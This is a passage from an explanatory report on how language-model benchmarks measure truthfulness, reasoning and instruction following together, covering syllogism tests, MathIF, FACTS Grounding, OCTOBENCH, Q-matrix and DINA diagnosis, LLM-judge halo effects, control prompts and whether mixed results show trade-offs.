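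Kartáč and colleagues also show that small content effects on this test mean very little. The English test set has 191 arguments, or about 48 of each kind, so a few random mistakes will make the groups look different. For a model with no bias and accuracy a, tested on N arguments of each kind, the expected content effect is approximately

200 × √(a(1 − a) / (πN))

With a = 0.984 and N = 48, this comes to about 2.0, so Gemini 3 Flash's 2.1 is about what would be expected from an unbiased model. Qwen3 4B's 14.7 is far too large to explain this way. Only four submissions to the English validity task had a content effect significantly larger than an unbiased model's.

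The competition ranked systems by accuracy divided by 1 + ln(1 + content effect), which magnifies this noise. Gemini 3 Flash scored 45.7 answering directly and 100 with the program, though its accuracy differed by less than two points.

Some of the answer keys were also doubtful. Kartáč and colleagues traced ten of their system's 21 errors on practice data to wrong labels. One valid argument was labelled invalid: all animals are flightless and all birds are animals, so no birds are not flightless. Other disputed items were ambiguous. "It is not true that any flower is a plant" could mean that no flowers are plants or only that some are not, and the correct verdict depends on which meaning is intended. When a model's accuracy is 98%, a few such items can account for all of its errors.

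### Grading the answer or the steps

All of these tests grade the model's answer. A random guess is right half the time on a syllogism with two possible answers, but only one time in 216 on the small grid puzzle, so syllogism tests are especially likely to give a model credit when its reasoning is wrong.

Dong, Jamnik and Liò (2026), in *Data-driven Machine Learning Cannot Reach Symbolic-level Logical Reasoning*, measured how often this happens. For each of the 256 forms of syllogism, they asked OpenAI's GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5-nano whether the premises and conclusion could all be true together, and graded the explanation as well as the answer. They repeated the test with different kinds of terms, including ordinary words and long strings of random letters.

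| Model and terms | Right answer | Right answer and right explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, random strings | 100.0% | 90.2% |
| GPT-5, ordinary words | 99.6% | 93.4% |
| GPT-5-nano, random strings | 96.5% | 86.7% |
| GPT-5-nano, ordinary words | 97.7% | 62.5% |

GPT-5-nano's answers were slightly better with ordinary words than with random strings, but it did much worse when its explanations were judged as well. GPT-5 gave 25 faulty explanations in the test where all its answers were correct.

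Grading only the steps would miss other failures. GPT-5 gave five correct explanations followed by the wrong answer when the terms were single letters. A model's explanation also might not describe how it reached its answer, and an LLM judge may miss faulty steps in the explanation.

Dong and colleagues argue that more training data can't produce fully reliable logic, because training stops once a model's answers are 100% correct, even if some explanations are still wrong. This is a good objection to training on answers alone, but it doesn't rule out training that also rewards correct steps. They also didn't train GPT-5 themselves, so their test can't show what further training would do.

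Some benchmarks avoid the choice by making the intermediate conclusions part of the answer. DERELAB requires a verdict after every message, so a model loses credit for each wrong intermediate conclusion even if its final one is right. Formal logic offers a stricter check, since a theorem prover accepts only conclusions that follow from the premises. However, the prover can check only the formulas it receives. In one of Kartáč and colleagues' examples, Qwen3 4B translated "not composed of computers" as a new property, "noncomputer", instead of the negation of "computer". The prover could not connect the two, so it rejected a valid argument.

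### Which reasoning tests still separate models

Ordinary syllogisms no longer distinguish the best models. By December 2025, six of the 14 models that Poddar and colleagues tested scored above 95%, and in 2026 GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash scored between 98% and 100% on similar tests. Reasoning models were close to saturating the small grid puzzles in ZebraLogic in early 2025. Generated tests can stay useful longer than fixed ones because evaluators can add houses, clues or messages when scores get too high.

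Evaluators have also turned to expert problems, which test knowledge as well as reasoning. In Artificial Analysis' results from October 2026, the leading models still missed more than a fifth of the questions in the reasoning half of HLE-Diamond and in the hard subset of CritPt. But a model that fails a research-level physics problem may have reasoned badly or may not have known a result needed to solve it.

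Most benchmarks test logical reasoning and knowledge together, but one way to separate them is to estimate how much of each a question requires. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) had a language model rate 16,108 benchmark questions on 18 scales, including logical reasoning and several kinds of knowledge. They then used the ratings to estimate the abilities of 15 models. The ratings showed that many of the benchmarks required abilities they did not claim to test. Among the models, knowledge depended mostly on size, while logical reasoning was stronger in those that wrote out a chain of thought, which suggests that the two are distinct abilities.

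## Can one prompt test several dimensions at once?

Most prompts already test several dimensions at once. The bridge question needs two dates, a subtraction and a sentence without commas, and even a question meant to test one ability usually needs others too. It is harder to tell from the scores which ability a model lacked. Whether evaluators can do so depends on how they grade the response and which other prompts they compare it with.

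### How many skills a question needs

*SKILLEVAL* (Arda, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) estimated how many skills each of 9,523 questions requires, using questions from five benchmarks, including IFEval and the science test GPQA. The researchers asked GPT-4o mini to list every skill needed to solve each question. In the October 2026 results, it listed an average of 2.9 skills per question.

Many of these skills were the same thing in different words. A program merged the 13,276 different descriptions in the lists into 100 groups by similarity of meaning. That reduced the average to 1.5 skills per question, but such heavy merging probably also combined some distinct skills. Three annotators then checked 780 question-skill pairs, and in 84% of them a majority agreed that the question needed the skill. They did not look for skills missing from the lists.

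These skills are also narrower than the three dimensions. For example, algebra and geometry could count as two skills, but both belong mostly to reasoning.

ADeLe, a set of questions that Zhou and colleagues rated on 18 scales, records how much of each ability a question needs, from 0 for none to 5 or more, whereas a list of skills shows only whether each one is needed. A puzzle about what follows from premises like "all A are B" might get a 4 for logical reasoning and a 0 for understanding other people's minds.

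Even a benchmark known for measuring one dimension can test others, which is easy to overlook. AA-Omniscience tests recall, but its prompt advises models to admit ignorance, so a wrong guess also goes against that advice. IFBench tests instruction following, but a model that fails its constraint on the ratio of statements to questions may just have miscounted.

Some benchmarks mix abilities on purpose. *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) presents 820 problems that are hard because they combine several demands, though most need only common knowledge. In one, a historian has a letter dated 4 October 1955 and asks which building hosted the meeting it describes. The letterhead includes a ZIP code, but the United States introduced ZIP codes in 1963, so the meeting probably never happened. A good answer requires knowing when ZIP codes began, inferring that the letter is suspect, and not naming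 a building just because the user asked for one.

Patel and colleagues also scored models separately on each category of problem. Most models' category scores were close to their overall scores. The researchers say this is because a typical problem tests several kinds of reasoning at once, and they advise against treating the category scores as measures of separate skills. Sorting mixed questions into categories is therefore not enough to separate the dimensions, and the grading must also distinguish between them.

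### Two scores for one response

Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, grade each response twice. Their benchmark, MathIF, has 420 mathematics problems, from GSM8K's school problems to olympiad questions and the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams. A third of the problems come with one constraint, a third with two and a third with three. The constraints include writing fewer than 500 words, using no commas, answering only in Chinese, and ending with the phrase "Any other questions?"

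A program checks the constraints, and the evaluators compare the final answer with the stored one whether or not the response met them. A response that solves the problem but contains a forbidden comma scores 1 for correctness and 0 for compliance. The researchers also gave the models the same problems without constraints as a baseline.

They tested 23 openly available models, all from 2025 or earlier. Six of them show the range of results:

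| Model | Met all constraints | Correct without constraints | Correct with constraints | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 50.7% | 71.4% | 64.3% | −7.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 43.8% | 72.6% | 70.0% | −2.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 41.4% | 71.2% | 54.0% | −17.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 22.1% | 59.8% | 36.4% | −23.3 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | 15.5% | 65.5% | 67.6% | +2.1 |
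| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 7.6% | 44.0% | 44.3% | +0.2 |

Qwen3-14B followed constraints best, but met all of them on only about half the prompts. Most models solved fewer problems when they also had constraints to follow. Fu and colleagues report each change as a percentage of the original score, which makes the drops look larger. For example, they report the 23-point drop for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B as 39%.

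The last two models in the table solved slightly more problems with constraints than without, but their compliance scores suggest they mostly ignored the constraints and so lost little by having them. Qwen3-32B is a better example of a model that coped with both solving the problems and following the constraints. It met all the constraints almost three times as often as Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, and it solved only 11 fewer problems out of 420 when constraints were added, which could be chance.

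The two scores show that correctness fell but not why. A word limit may leave a model less room to work through a problem. A format constraint may also change how the final answer looks, so that a correct answer is marked wrong because it doesn't match the stored one. Fu and colleagues checked by hand that no constraint contradicted its problem, but this check doesn't rule out either explanation.

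Scoring each response for both correctness and compliance also made it possible to count how often models solved the problem but broke a constraint, and to test whether training for reasoning changed compliance. The drops may differ in size for the models of late 2026, which are much better at mathematics.

### Making one score depend on another

Separate scores can give credit to responses nobody would want, such as a summary that is faithful to its document but too vague to be useful. FACTS Grounding avoids this by counting a response's accuracy only if the response addresses the user's request.

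In the original version of the test, described in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) disqualified a response only if all three LLM judges found it inadequate. This lenient gate removes the worst responses and keeps the focus on accuracy.

The gate lowered scores by 1% to 5%, which was enough to change the leader:

| Model | Score before the gate | Score after the gate |
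|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 85.8% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental | 85.6% | 83.6% |

The difference between the columns is the share of responses that were faithful to the document but did not address the request, which was 2.9% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Without the first column, a reader could not tell how many failures were evasive and how many contained unsupported claims.

Jacovi and colleagues kept reasoning largely out of the test by excluding prompts that needed mathematics or complex reasoning, but some other demands remain. One prompt asks for headed sections with exactly three bullet points each. The judges decide only whether the response addresses the request and whether the document supports its claims, so a response with four bullet points per section could pass.

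Cheng and colleagues give more detail in a later FACTS test, which uses questions about images. Human annotators list the essential facts for each answer. A judge then decides separately whether the response covers those facts and whether it contradicts the list, the image or common knowledge. The main score counts only responses that pass both checks.

Cheng and colleagues report the pass rate for each check and for both together, so readers can work out the share of responses with each combination of results by subtraction. GPT-5 covered the essential facts in 59.9% of its responses and passed both checks in 44.1%, which means 15.8% covered the facts but also contained a contradiction.

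| Model (2025) | Passed both | Covered the facts but had a contradiction | No contradiction but missed essential facts | Failed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.9% | 20.8% | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| GPT-5 | 44.1% | 15.8% | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| Grok 4 | 25.7% | 32.1% | 6.3% | 35.9% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 had similar main scores but tended to fail differently. Gemini more often included the essential facts along with something false, while GPT-5 more often left out something essential. However, coverage does not purely measure instruction following, since a model may leave out a fact because it doesn't know it.

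### Rubrics with labelled criteria

A rubric can cover more dimensions if each criterion has a label for the dimension it tests. In HealthBench, OpenAI's test of responses to medical questions, each criterion belongs to one of five axes: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality and instruction following (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025). Evaluators can then calculate a score for each axis from the same set of responses.

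HealthBench has no axis for reasoning, so a wrong conclusion drawn from correctly stated symptoms would probably count against accuracy. Its instruction-following axis covers instructions such as a requested format, but only when following them does not compromise medical safety. A low score on that axis could therefore come from either a medical mistake or a missed instruction.

A coding agent can write working code while breaking a project's rules about how to make changes, so the final product may not show which instructions it followed. In *OCTOBENCH*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore have judges read a record of everything the agent did. Their benchmark has 217 tasks and 7,098 yes-or-no checks, or about 33 per task. They group the checks by the source of the instruction, such as the user, the system prompt or a project's policy files.

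The eight models they tested, all from around late 2025, passed most of the checks but rarely passed every check on a task:

| Model | Average share of checks passed | Tasks with every check passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.6% | 28.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 83.9% | 18.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.9% | 14.7% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 80.3% | 9.8% |

If failures were independent, a model that passed 85.6% of checks would pass all 33 on fewer than 1% of tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 did so on 28%. Some checks don't apply to every run, but most of the difference is probably because failures cluster in certain tasks.

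All-pass scores also magnify disagreements between judges. Depending on which of the three judges graded it, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 85.0% to 86.9% of individual checks, but passed every check on 25.9% to 31.3% of tasks. Agents in late 2026 still have trouble with long sets of rules, as their scores on HANDBOOK.md show.

### What a single mark hides

The same arithmetic applies when the criteria are the three dimensions. A model that passes each dimension 90% of the time, independently, passes all three on 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9% of prompts. Another model could get the same score by passing two dimensions 99% of the time and the third only 74.4% of the time. The all-pass score alone therefore can't distinguish a model with one serious weakness from one that performs evenly.

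Marking a response pass or fail on each of three dimensions gives eight possible outcomes. A single all-pass mark identifies only the outcome in which everything is right and combines the other seven. An average shows how many dimensions a response failed but not which ones, so a legal brief with an invented case gets the same two-thirds score as an accurate one in the wrong format.

All-pass scores fall as evaluators add criteria, so they can also make a model look less able than it is. Zhou and colleagues call this effect "amalgamation" and give the example of ten simple additions that count as one question. An all-pass score is a good measure of how often a user gets a fully correct response, but not of any single ability.

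### Q-matrices and the DINA model

Designers of school exams have the same problem when a question needs several skills. One of their tools is the Q-matrix, a table with a row for each question and a column for each skill. An entry is 1 if the question needs the skill and 0 if it doesn't. Here is a small one for the bridge question and three simpler prompts:

| Prompt | Knowledge | Reasoning | Constraints |
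|---|---|---|---|
| In what year did workers finish the Eiffel Tower? | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One tower dates from 1850 and another from 1867. How many years apart are they? | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Describe rain in one sentence without commas. | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The full bridge question | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Liu, Xu and Gu (2026), in *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models*, combine a Q-matrix with a statistical model called DINA. DINA assumes that a question requires every skill marked in its row. Write αₖ = 1 if a language model has skill k and 0 if it lacks it, and qₖ for the question's entry in column k. Then, for three skills,

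η = α₁^q₁ × α₂^q₂ × α₃^q₃

A skill that the question doesn't need has an exponent of 0, so it contributes a factor of 1. The product η is therefore 1 if the model has every skill the question needs, and 0 if even one is missing. The chance of a correct response is

P = c if η = 1, and P = g if η = 0

Here c is usually a little below 1, because a model with all the skills can still make a mistake, and g is usually above 0, because a model that lacks a skill can still guess correctly.

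Suppose c is 0.95 and g is 0.05 for all four prompts, and a model knows the dates and can subtract but can't keep to constraints. It has a 95% chance of passing each of the first two prompts and a 5% chance of passing the third. Its chance on the bridge question is also 5%, the same as for a model with none of the skills. Seven of the eight possible combinations of the three skills give that 5% chance, so repeating the bridge question would never reveal which skill was missing. The three simpler prompts give a different pattern of pass rates for each combination.

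DINA is a poor fit when one skill can make up for another. A model can work out how many years separate the bridge and the tower by remembering the gap, or by remembering both dates and subtracting. An alternative called DINO gives the higher chance, c, to any model with at least one of the marked skills. If a model remembers the gap but can't subtract, an evaluator who uses DINA, and so assumes that the question needs both skills, may wrongly conclude from its correct answer that it can subtract.

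Liu and colleagues chose DINA for hard mathematics problems, which often need several skills together. Zhou and colleagues make a similar comparison using ADeLe's scales. In their example, a system with levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities faces a question that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. They predict failure because the second ability is too low, even though the third is much higher than necessary. SkillEval uses a more flexible model, a neural network in which strength in one skill can partly offset weakness in another.

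Nobody knows in advance which skills a model has, so researchers estimate them from many graded responses. Liu and colleagues used the results of 2,765 models on 903 problems to estimate 28 skills. Their program drafts a Q-matrix by grouping problems with similar text, then revises it where the models' results point to different skills.

Such estimates need enough questions for each skill. *Beyond Scores* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) estimated 35 mathematical abilities for 41 models. For most abilities, the estimates broadly agreed with the models' accuracy on the relevant questions, but they were unreliable for abilities with fewer than ten questions.

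The estimates can be stable when there is enough data. When Arda and colleagues trained SkillEval five times from different starting points, the estimates for each skill correlated at 0.96 on average between runs. For a comparable method without named skills, the correlation was about zero. But stability doesn't prove that the names are right, because a mislabelled skill could give equally consistent results.

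### When one judgment affects another

Separate marks are useful only if the grader judges each dimension separately. This is easy for MathIF, which uses one check for the constraints and another for the final answer. An LLM judge that reads the whole response may give it a higher mark for style because the content seems accurate, which psychologists call a halo effect. *Curse of Knowledge* (2025) reports that LLM judges tend to give similar scores across dimensions even when a response is weaker on some of them, especially in creative writing.

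One remedy is to ask for each mark separately. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) tested this on Portuguese-language school essays marked on five competencies. It measured halo as the correlation that remained between the marks after allowing for essay quality and judge strictness. For six cheaper judges, requesting each mark in a separate call cut the median correlation from 0.31 to 0.16, and the correlation fell for five of the six.

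On two sets of English essays, the typical LLM judge showed less halo than either of the trained human raters, but Sunkavalli considers the comparison unresolved because the figures change considerably with the method of calculation. The five competencies also differ from truthfulness, reasoning and instruction following, so the effect could be larger or smaller for a judge marking those three. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* has its judges assess one criterion at a time in its main tests, to avoid halo effects. This costs more, because a rubric with seven criteria needs seven calls instead of one.

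### Control prompts

Even perfect grading of the full prompt can't explain why a model failed. If a response to the bridge question gives the wrong gap, the model may be unable to subtract, or the effort of avoiding commas may have interfered. Evaluators can investigate by also giving the model simpler versions of the prompt:

- **The problem alone:** the bridge question without its constraints.
- **The constraints on an easy task:** a request to describe rain in one sentence without commas.
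- **The facts supplied:** the problem with both completion dates in the prompt.
- **All demands together:** the original question.

Suppose an evaluator writes 100 questions like this one and gets the following results:

| Version | Correct answers | Constraints met |
|---|---|---|
| Facts supplied | 98 | not tested |
| Problem alone | 80 | not tested |
| Constraints on an easy task | not tested | 95 |
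| All demands together | 70 | 85 |

Comparing the rows suggests that weak reasoning accounts for about 2 of the 30 wrong answers in the last row. Another 18 appear when the model has to supply the dates itself, so they probably come from missing or mistaken knowledge. The last 10 appear only when the constraints are added. Compliance also falls by 10 when the real problem replaces the easy task, so the constraints and the problem each seem to make the other harder. An evaluator who saw only the last row might blame weak reasoning for all 30 wrong answers.

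This breakdown is approximate because supplying the dates also hints at how to solve the problem, and adding constraints makes the prompt longer. A difference of a few questions out of 100 could easily be chance, so evaluators should run each version several times.

MathIF includes two of these versions, the problem alone and all demands together. Most of its problems already supply the facts they need. It does not test the same constraints on an easy task. Models followed the constraints more often on the school problems from GSM8K than on the harder sets, which suggests that difficult mathematics interferes with compliance. But Qwen3-14B met all the constraints on only half the prompts, and it might have broken many of the same constraints on an easy task, such as describing rain.

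## What does it mean when a model passes one dimension and fails another?

Suppose a model gives the right gap on the bridge question but uses a comma. An evaluator might conclude that it reasons well and follows instructions badly, or that it sacrificed the constraint to get the subtraction right. A single response can't support either conclusion, because a mixed result like this has at least five possible explanations:

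| Explanation | How it could lead to the comma | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The grader erred | The program also searched the model's working, where commas were allowed | Read the response |
| Chance | The model usually leaves commas out but slipped this time | Run the prompt again several times |
| Missing ability | The model can't write a sentence this long without a comma | Ask for a comma-free sentence on an easy subject |
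| Unused ability | The model can do it but habitually puts a comma before "because" | Reword or stress the constraint |
| Conflicting demands | Working out the gap makes the model lose track of the constraint | Test each demand alone, then both together |

More than one explanation can apply to the same failure. For example, a habit might make a comma likely but not certain, so the same prompt would pass on some runs and fail on others. It makes sense to rule out a grading error first, since reading the response takes a minute and the model may not have failed.

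### Failures by chance

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so they can pass a prompt on one run and fail it on the next. Suppose a model gives the right answer 95% of the time and meets the prompt's constraints 95% of the time, and neither affects the other. It will do both in about 90% of its responses, but in another 9.5% it will pass one dimension and fail the other, even though it is equally good at both.

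Repeating the prompt helps distinguish a slip from a weakness. One broken constraint in ten runs would be unremarkable for this model, but the chance of it breaking one in all three of three runs is 1 in 8,000. Some evaluators turn off the random choice of words to make their results reproducible. They then learn very little from repeating a prompt, so they have to reword it.

Even the best models of late 2026 sometimes fail easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) describes a Google DeepMind benchmark with 544 prompts in 136 families, each with four closely related versions of a simple task. In one prompt, the model is given a picture of coffee mugs and has to count the ones in front that have no steam rising from them. Thirteen of the families test constraints.

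| Measure | Top five models, November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Right on a single attempt | 96% to 98% |
| Right at least once in a family | 100% |
| Right every time in a family | 80.5% to 92.4% |

Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest for being right every time. Across the 18 models tested, the gap between the score for being right once and the score for being right every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points.

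Some of these failures reflect consistent weaknesses rather than chance. The score combines repeated runs with different versions of a task, so a model loses credit if it always fails one version. In addition, 73% of the models' wrong answers were on tasks that require looking closely at an image. Extra reasoning helped much less on these tasks than on text, which suggests that the models sometimes could not see what the question asked about.

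Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one of five earlier models had failed at least once in four attempts, and they chose questions on which a failure would look absurd. The 92% is therefore also not a success rate for easy questions in general.

### Ability and tendency

If a model fails even when the task is easy, the instruction is clear and nothing else competes for its attention, it probably lacks the ability. If it can do the task but often doesn't, the failure comes from a tendency. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, express the difference mathematically. They start with a standard formula from educational testing, in which θ is the model's ability and b is the difficulty of the item:

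P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The chance of success, P, rises from near 0 to near 1 as ability passes difficulty, and the parameter a sets how sharply it rises. More ability never lowers P.

A tendency can be too strong as well as too weak. Their example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so the $30 gamble is best. A reckless model would take the long shot and an overcautious one would take the $10. Success requires a level of risk aversion within an "ideal band", which has a lower limit l and an upper limit u:

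P = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

Here θ is the strength of the tendency, and A scales the curve so that its peak is 1. The researchers also make the curve steeper when the band is narrow. For this question, they place the band between −3 and 1. With a basic steepness of 1, their full formula gives a model a 100% chance of success in the middle of the band, about 54% at either limit, and about 4% at a risk aversion of 3. If the upper limit is infinite, so that a model can't have too much of the tendency, the formula becomes the one for ability.

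One of the four tendencies they study is answering questions beyond the model's knowledge. A model that does this too much gives wrong answers, and one that does it too little abstains on questions it could have answered. Two models with the same knowledge can therefore score very differently on AA-Omniscience.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues wrote easy multiple-choice questions to keep ability from affecting the measurement. Each question has three options, two that attract models with opposite biases and one that should attract neither. They then pushed six families of models toward each bias and measured how far the models' tendencies shifted. Estimates from one benchmark predicted behavior on other tasks. Ability and tendency together predicted success better than either alone.

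Control prompts that pair the constraint with an easy task can help explain a mixed result. If the model still fails the constraint, but passes when the instruction is worded differently, the failure more likely reflects a tendency than a lack of ability.

### Prompts that contradict themselves

Sometimes no response can pass every check because the prompt contradicts itself. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a request for an email of exactly five sentences that later asks for at least ten. A grader that checks these two constraints separately will fail every model on at least one. Evaluators should therefore look for contradictions in the prompt before attributing a failure to the model.

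The researchers added contradictions like this to 100 prompts and tested whether models noticed them. When asked directly whether a prompt contained a conflict, Claude 4.5 Sonnet had an average F1 of 87.3%. When asked only to answer the prompts, it told the user about the problem in just 45% of cases, asking for clarification in 36% and choosing a resolution and saying so in 9%. GPT-4o had an F1 of 84.9% on detection, but it answered prompts containing one or two conflicts without mentioning them 97.5% of the time. These models from 2024 and 2025 could usually find a contradiction but often didn't mention it, an example of unused ability.

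### Models told to give the wrong answer

An instruction can also conflict with what a model normally does. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (Farajidizaji and Raina, 2026) gave models familiar tasks with unusual instructions. The models had to choose an incorrect option on a multiple-choice question, give the opposite of a text's sentiment, or return twice the answer to an arithmetic problem. They also did each task in the ordinary way, which showed whether they knew the right answer.

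The main measure is a failure rate:

failure rate = (right answer under both instructions) / (right answer under the ordinary instruction)

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 multiple-choice questions correctly. When it is then told to choose an incorrect option, it still chooses the correct one on 60 of those 80, so its failure rate at following the instruction is 75%. The measure excludes the 20 questions the model first got wrong, because a wrong choice there may only mean that it didn't know the answer.

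The need to leave out texts that the model misreads is clearest in the sentiment task. On one set of short informal texts, the largest model gave the true label for 90.2% under the ordinary instruction and for 10.0% when told to reverse the label. Its failure rate in following the reversal instruction was only 2.7%. Most of the 10.0% were texts it had misread, so reversing its answer as instructed produced the true label.

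The study, from July 2026, used five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 model:

| Parameters | Accuracy, science questions | Failure rate, science questions | Failure rate, film reviews | Failure rate, arithmetic (MultiArith) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 65.0% | 79.8% | 93.6% | 60.7% |
| 2 billion | 80.3% | 92.1% | 84.1% | 21.5% |
| 4 billion | 91.7% | 36.1% | 36.8% | 19.9% |
| 9 billion | 94.5% | 20.1% | 49.9% | 5.2% |
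| 27 billion | 97.5% | 0.5% | 8.6% | 17.7% |

Larger models mostly followed the instruction more often, but on the science questions the two-billion-parameter model answered more questions correctly than the smallest model and was also more likely to give the correct answer when told not to. The middling failure rates are hard to interpret because a model choosing at random would fail 25% of the time on four-option questions and 50% of the time on film reviews.

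Qwen3.5-27B has the top IFEval score on the LLM Stats leaderboard, yet in the arithmetic column it gave the original answer instead of doubling it on about 31 of 180 problems, averaged over three wordings of the instruction. A model that solves 97% of these problems can almost certainly double a small number, so a lack of ability is unlikely to explain the failures.

Grader error could explain some of the failures. The program reads the last number in the response, so it would read "24, which is twice 12" as 12 and count it as a failure. The prompt asked for only the final answer, so that response would still have broken an instruction, though a different one. The program can also overstate how well a model follows instructions, because it counts only the original answer as a failure. If the right answer is 12 and the instruction asks for 24, a response of 23 isn't counted as a failure.

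For multiple-choice questions, Farajidizaji and Raina avoided this problem by scoring the letters A to D as the model's first token and counting the highest-scoring letter as its answer, without reading a written response. Because they also turned off the models' thinking mode, the model could not write down the right answer before avoiding it, and some failures may come from having to do both steps at once. They acknowledge that their measure shows when models fail but not why.

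In at least one case, the effect of wording suggests that a model failed at a task it was able to do. On sentences from financial news, the nine-billion-parameter model failed 57% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 47 points across three wordings of the instruction. The failure rate was therefore more than 80 points higher under the worst wording than under the best. The model could reverse the labels, but whether it did depended on the wording. The study didn't include frontier models, so it doesn't show how often they make the same mistake.

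### When an instruction conflicts with the truth

If a user tells a model to pick a wrong option and it picks the right one, the model has given a true answer but disobeyed the user. The same response would pass a factual benchmark and fail an instruction-following one.

But obeying would not have been untruthful. Suppose a user asks for an incorrect completion date for the Eiffel Tower, to use in a quiz, and the model replies "1887". In context, the reply means that 1887 is an incorrect date, which is true and misleads nobody. An answer key would mark it false only because the key doesn't account for the instruction. The wrong-answer tests therefore measure a conflict between an instruction and the model's habit of answering correctly.

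Obedience and truthfulness conflict when someone will take the false statement as fact, as with the brochure that gives 1887 as the completion date. A question with a false premise can create a similar conflict, because answering it as asked may mean accepting the premise. In both cases, an evaluator has to decide which behavior should pass, and can consult the rules that developers publish for their models.

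OpenAI publishes its rules in a document called the Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI, October 2026) organizes them around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and honesty. According to Newsroom America's summary, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, and faithfulness to human intent is the foundation of the approach.

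The Model Spec settles conflicts mainly through a chain of command. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct the model within them, and users direct it within the limits both set. Each rule has a level that determines who can override it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, explains that users can explicitly override user-level principles, while guidelines are weaker defaults that can be overridden without an explicit instruction. Whether an instruction can override an honesty rule therefore depends on the rule's level and who gave the instruction.

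OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives a reason for relying on a chain of command. If OpenAI trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, OpenAI would be deciding moral questions very broadly.

The quiz request should be easy under these rules, because the user explicitly wants a wrong date and nobody is deceived. The brochure is harder, because its readers did not ask for a false date. Under the rules, models should also account for the foreseeable consequences of their actions, and point out what a user may have overlooked while leaving the decision to the user. A model that followed them would probably say that the tower was completed in 1889 and ask whether the user wanted to correct the brochure. If the user insisted, the right response is less clear and would depend partly on the harm the false date might cause.

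*SpecEval* (2025) notes that Anthropic trains its Claude models to be "helpful, honest, and harmless", using a set of principles it calls a constitution. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's emphasis on rules. Both companies' documents describe intended behavior, and *SpecEval* reports significant gaps between such documents and what models do. A benchmark that tests these conflicts should therefore state which behavior it counts as correct, or its scores will partly reflect a disagreement about the rules.

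### Do mixed results show a trade-off?

Fu and colleagues sorted four models' responses to MathIF, the set of mathematics problems with added constraints, by whether the answer was correct and whether it met every constraint. Responses that did both were rarer than those that were only correct, and rarer than those that only met the constraints. The researchers took this as a sign that models "frequently sacrifice one objective to achieve the other".

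But the same pattern can appear when neither objective affects the other. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, one of the four models, was correct on 153 of the 420 problems (36.43%) and met all the constraints on 93 (22.14%). If the two were independent, the share of responses that did both would be 0.3643 × 0.2214, or about 8%. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| Expected if independent (calculated from the published rates) | Met all constraints | Broke a constraint | Total |
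|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 34 (8%) | 119 (28%) | 153 (36%) |
| Incorrect | 59 (14%) | 208 (50%) | 267 (64%) |
| Total | 93 (22%) | 327 (78%) | 420 |

By chance alone, passing both dimensions would be rarer than either kind of mixed result, so the ranking of these groups by size is no evidence that the model sacrificed one dimension for the other.

Suppose a share c of a model's responses are correct and a share f follow every constraint. If the two are independent, cf of the responses do both, c(1 − f) are correct but not compliant, and f(1 − c) are compliant but not correct. The first group is smaller than the second when f is below one half, and smaller than the third when c is below one half. Any model that scores under 50% on both measures should therefore show the pattern Fu and colleagues describe, unless success on one makes success on the other more likely.

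Three of the four models they plotted score under 50% on both measures. The fourth, Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, was correct on 51.9% of problems and compliant on 13.6%. If correctness and compliance were independent, 7.0% of its responses would be both correct and compliant and 6.5% would be only compliant, a difference of about two responses out of 420. A reversal that small could easily be chance. Qwen3-32B, which they did not plot, scored higher on both measures, and under independence about 31% of its responses would be both and 13% only compliant. A better model would therefore appear to make fewer sacrifices simply because it scored higher.

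A fairer test compares the number of responses that were correct and met the constraints with the number expected if the two were independent. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the expected number is 34, and the actual count would typically differ from that by about four through chance alone. A count below about 26 would be reasonable evidence that correct responses were less likely than incorrect ones to meet the constraints.

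Even this test can mislead if it mixes easy and hard problems. In the invented results below, doing both is rarer than independence predicts among the easy problems and among the hard ones, but more common when an evaluator combines them:

| Problems | Correct | Met all constraints | Expected to do both | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 easy | 80 | 60 | 48 | 44 |
| 100 hard | 20 | 20 | 4 | 2 |
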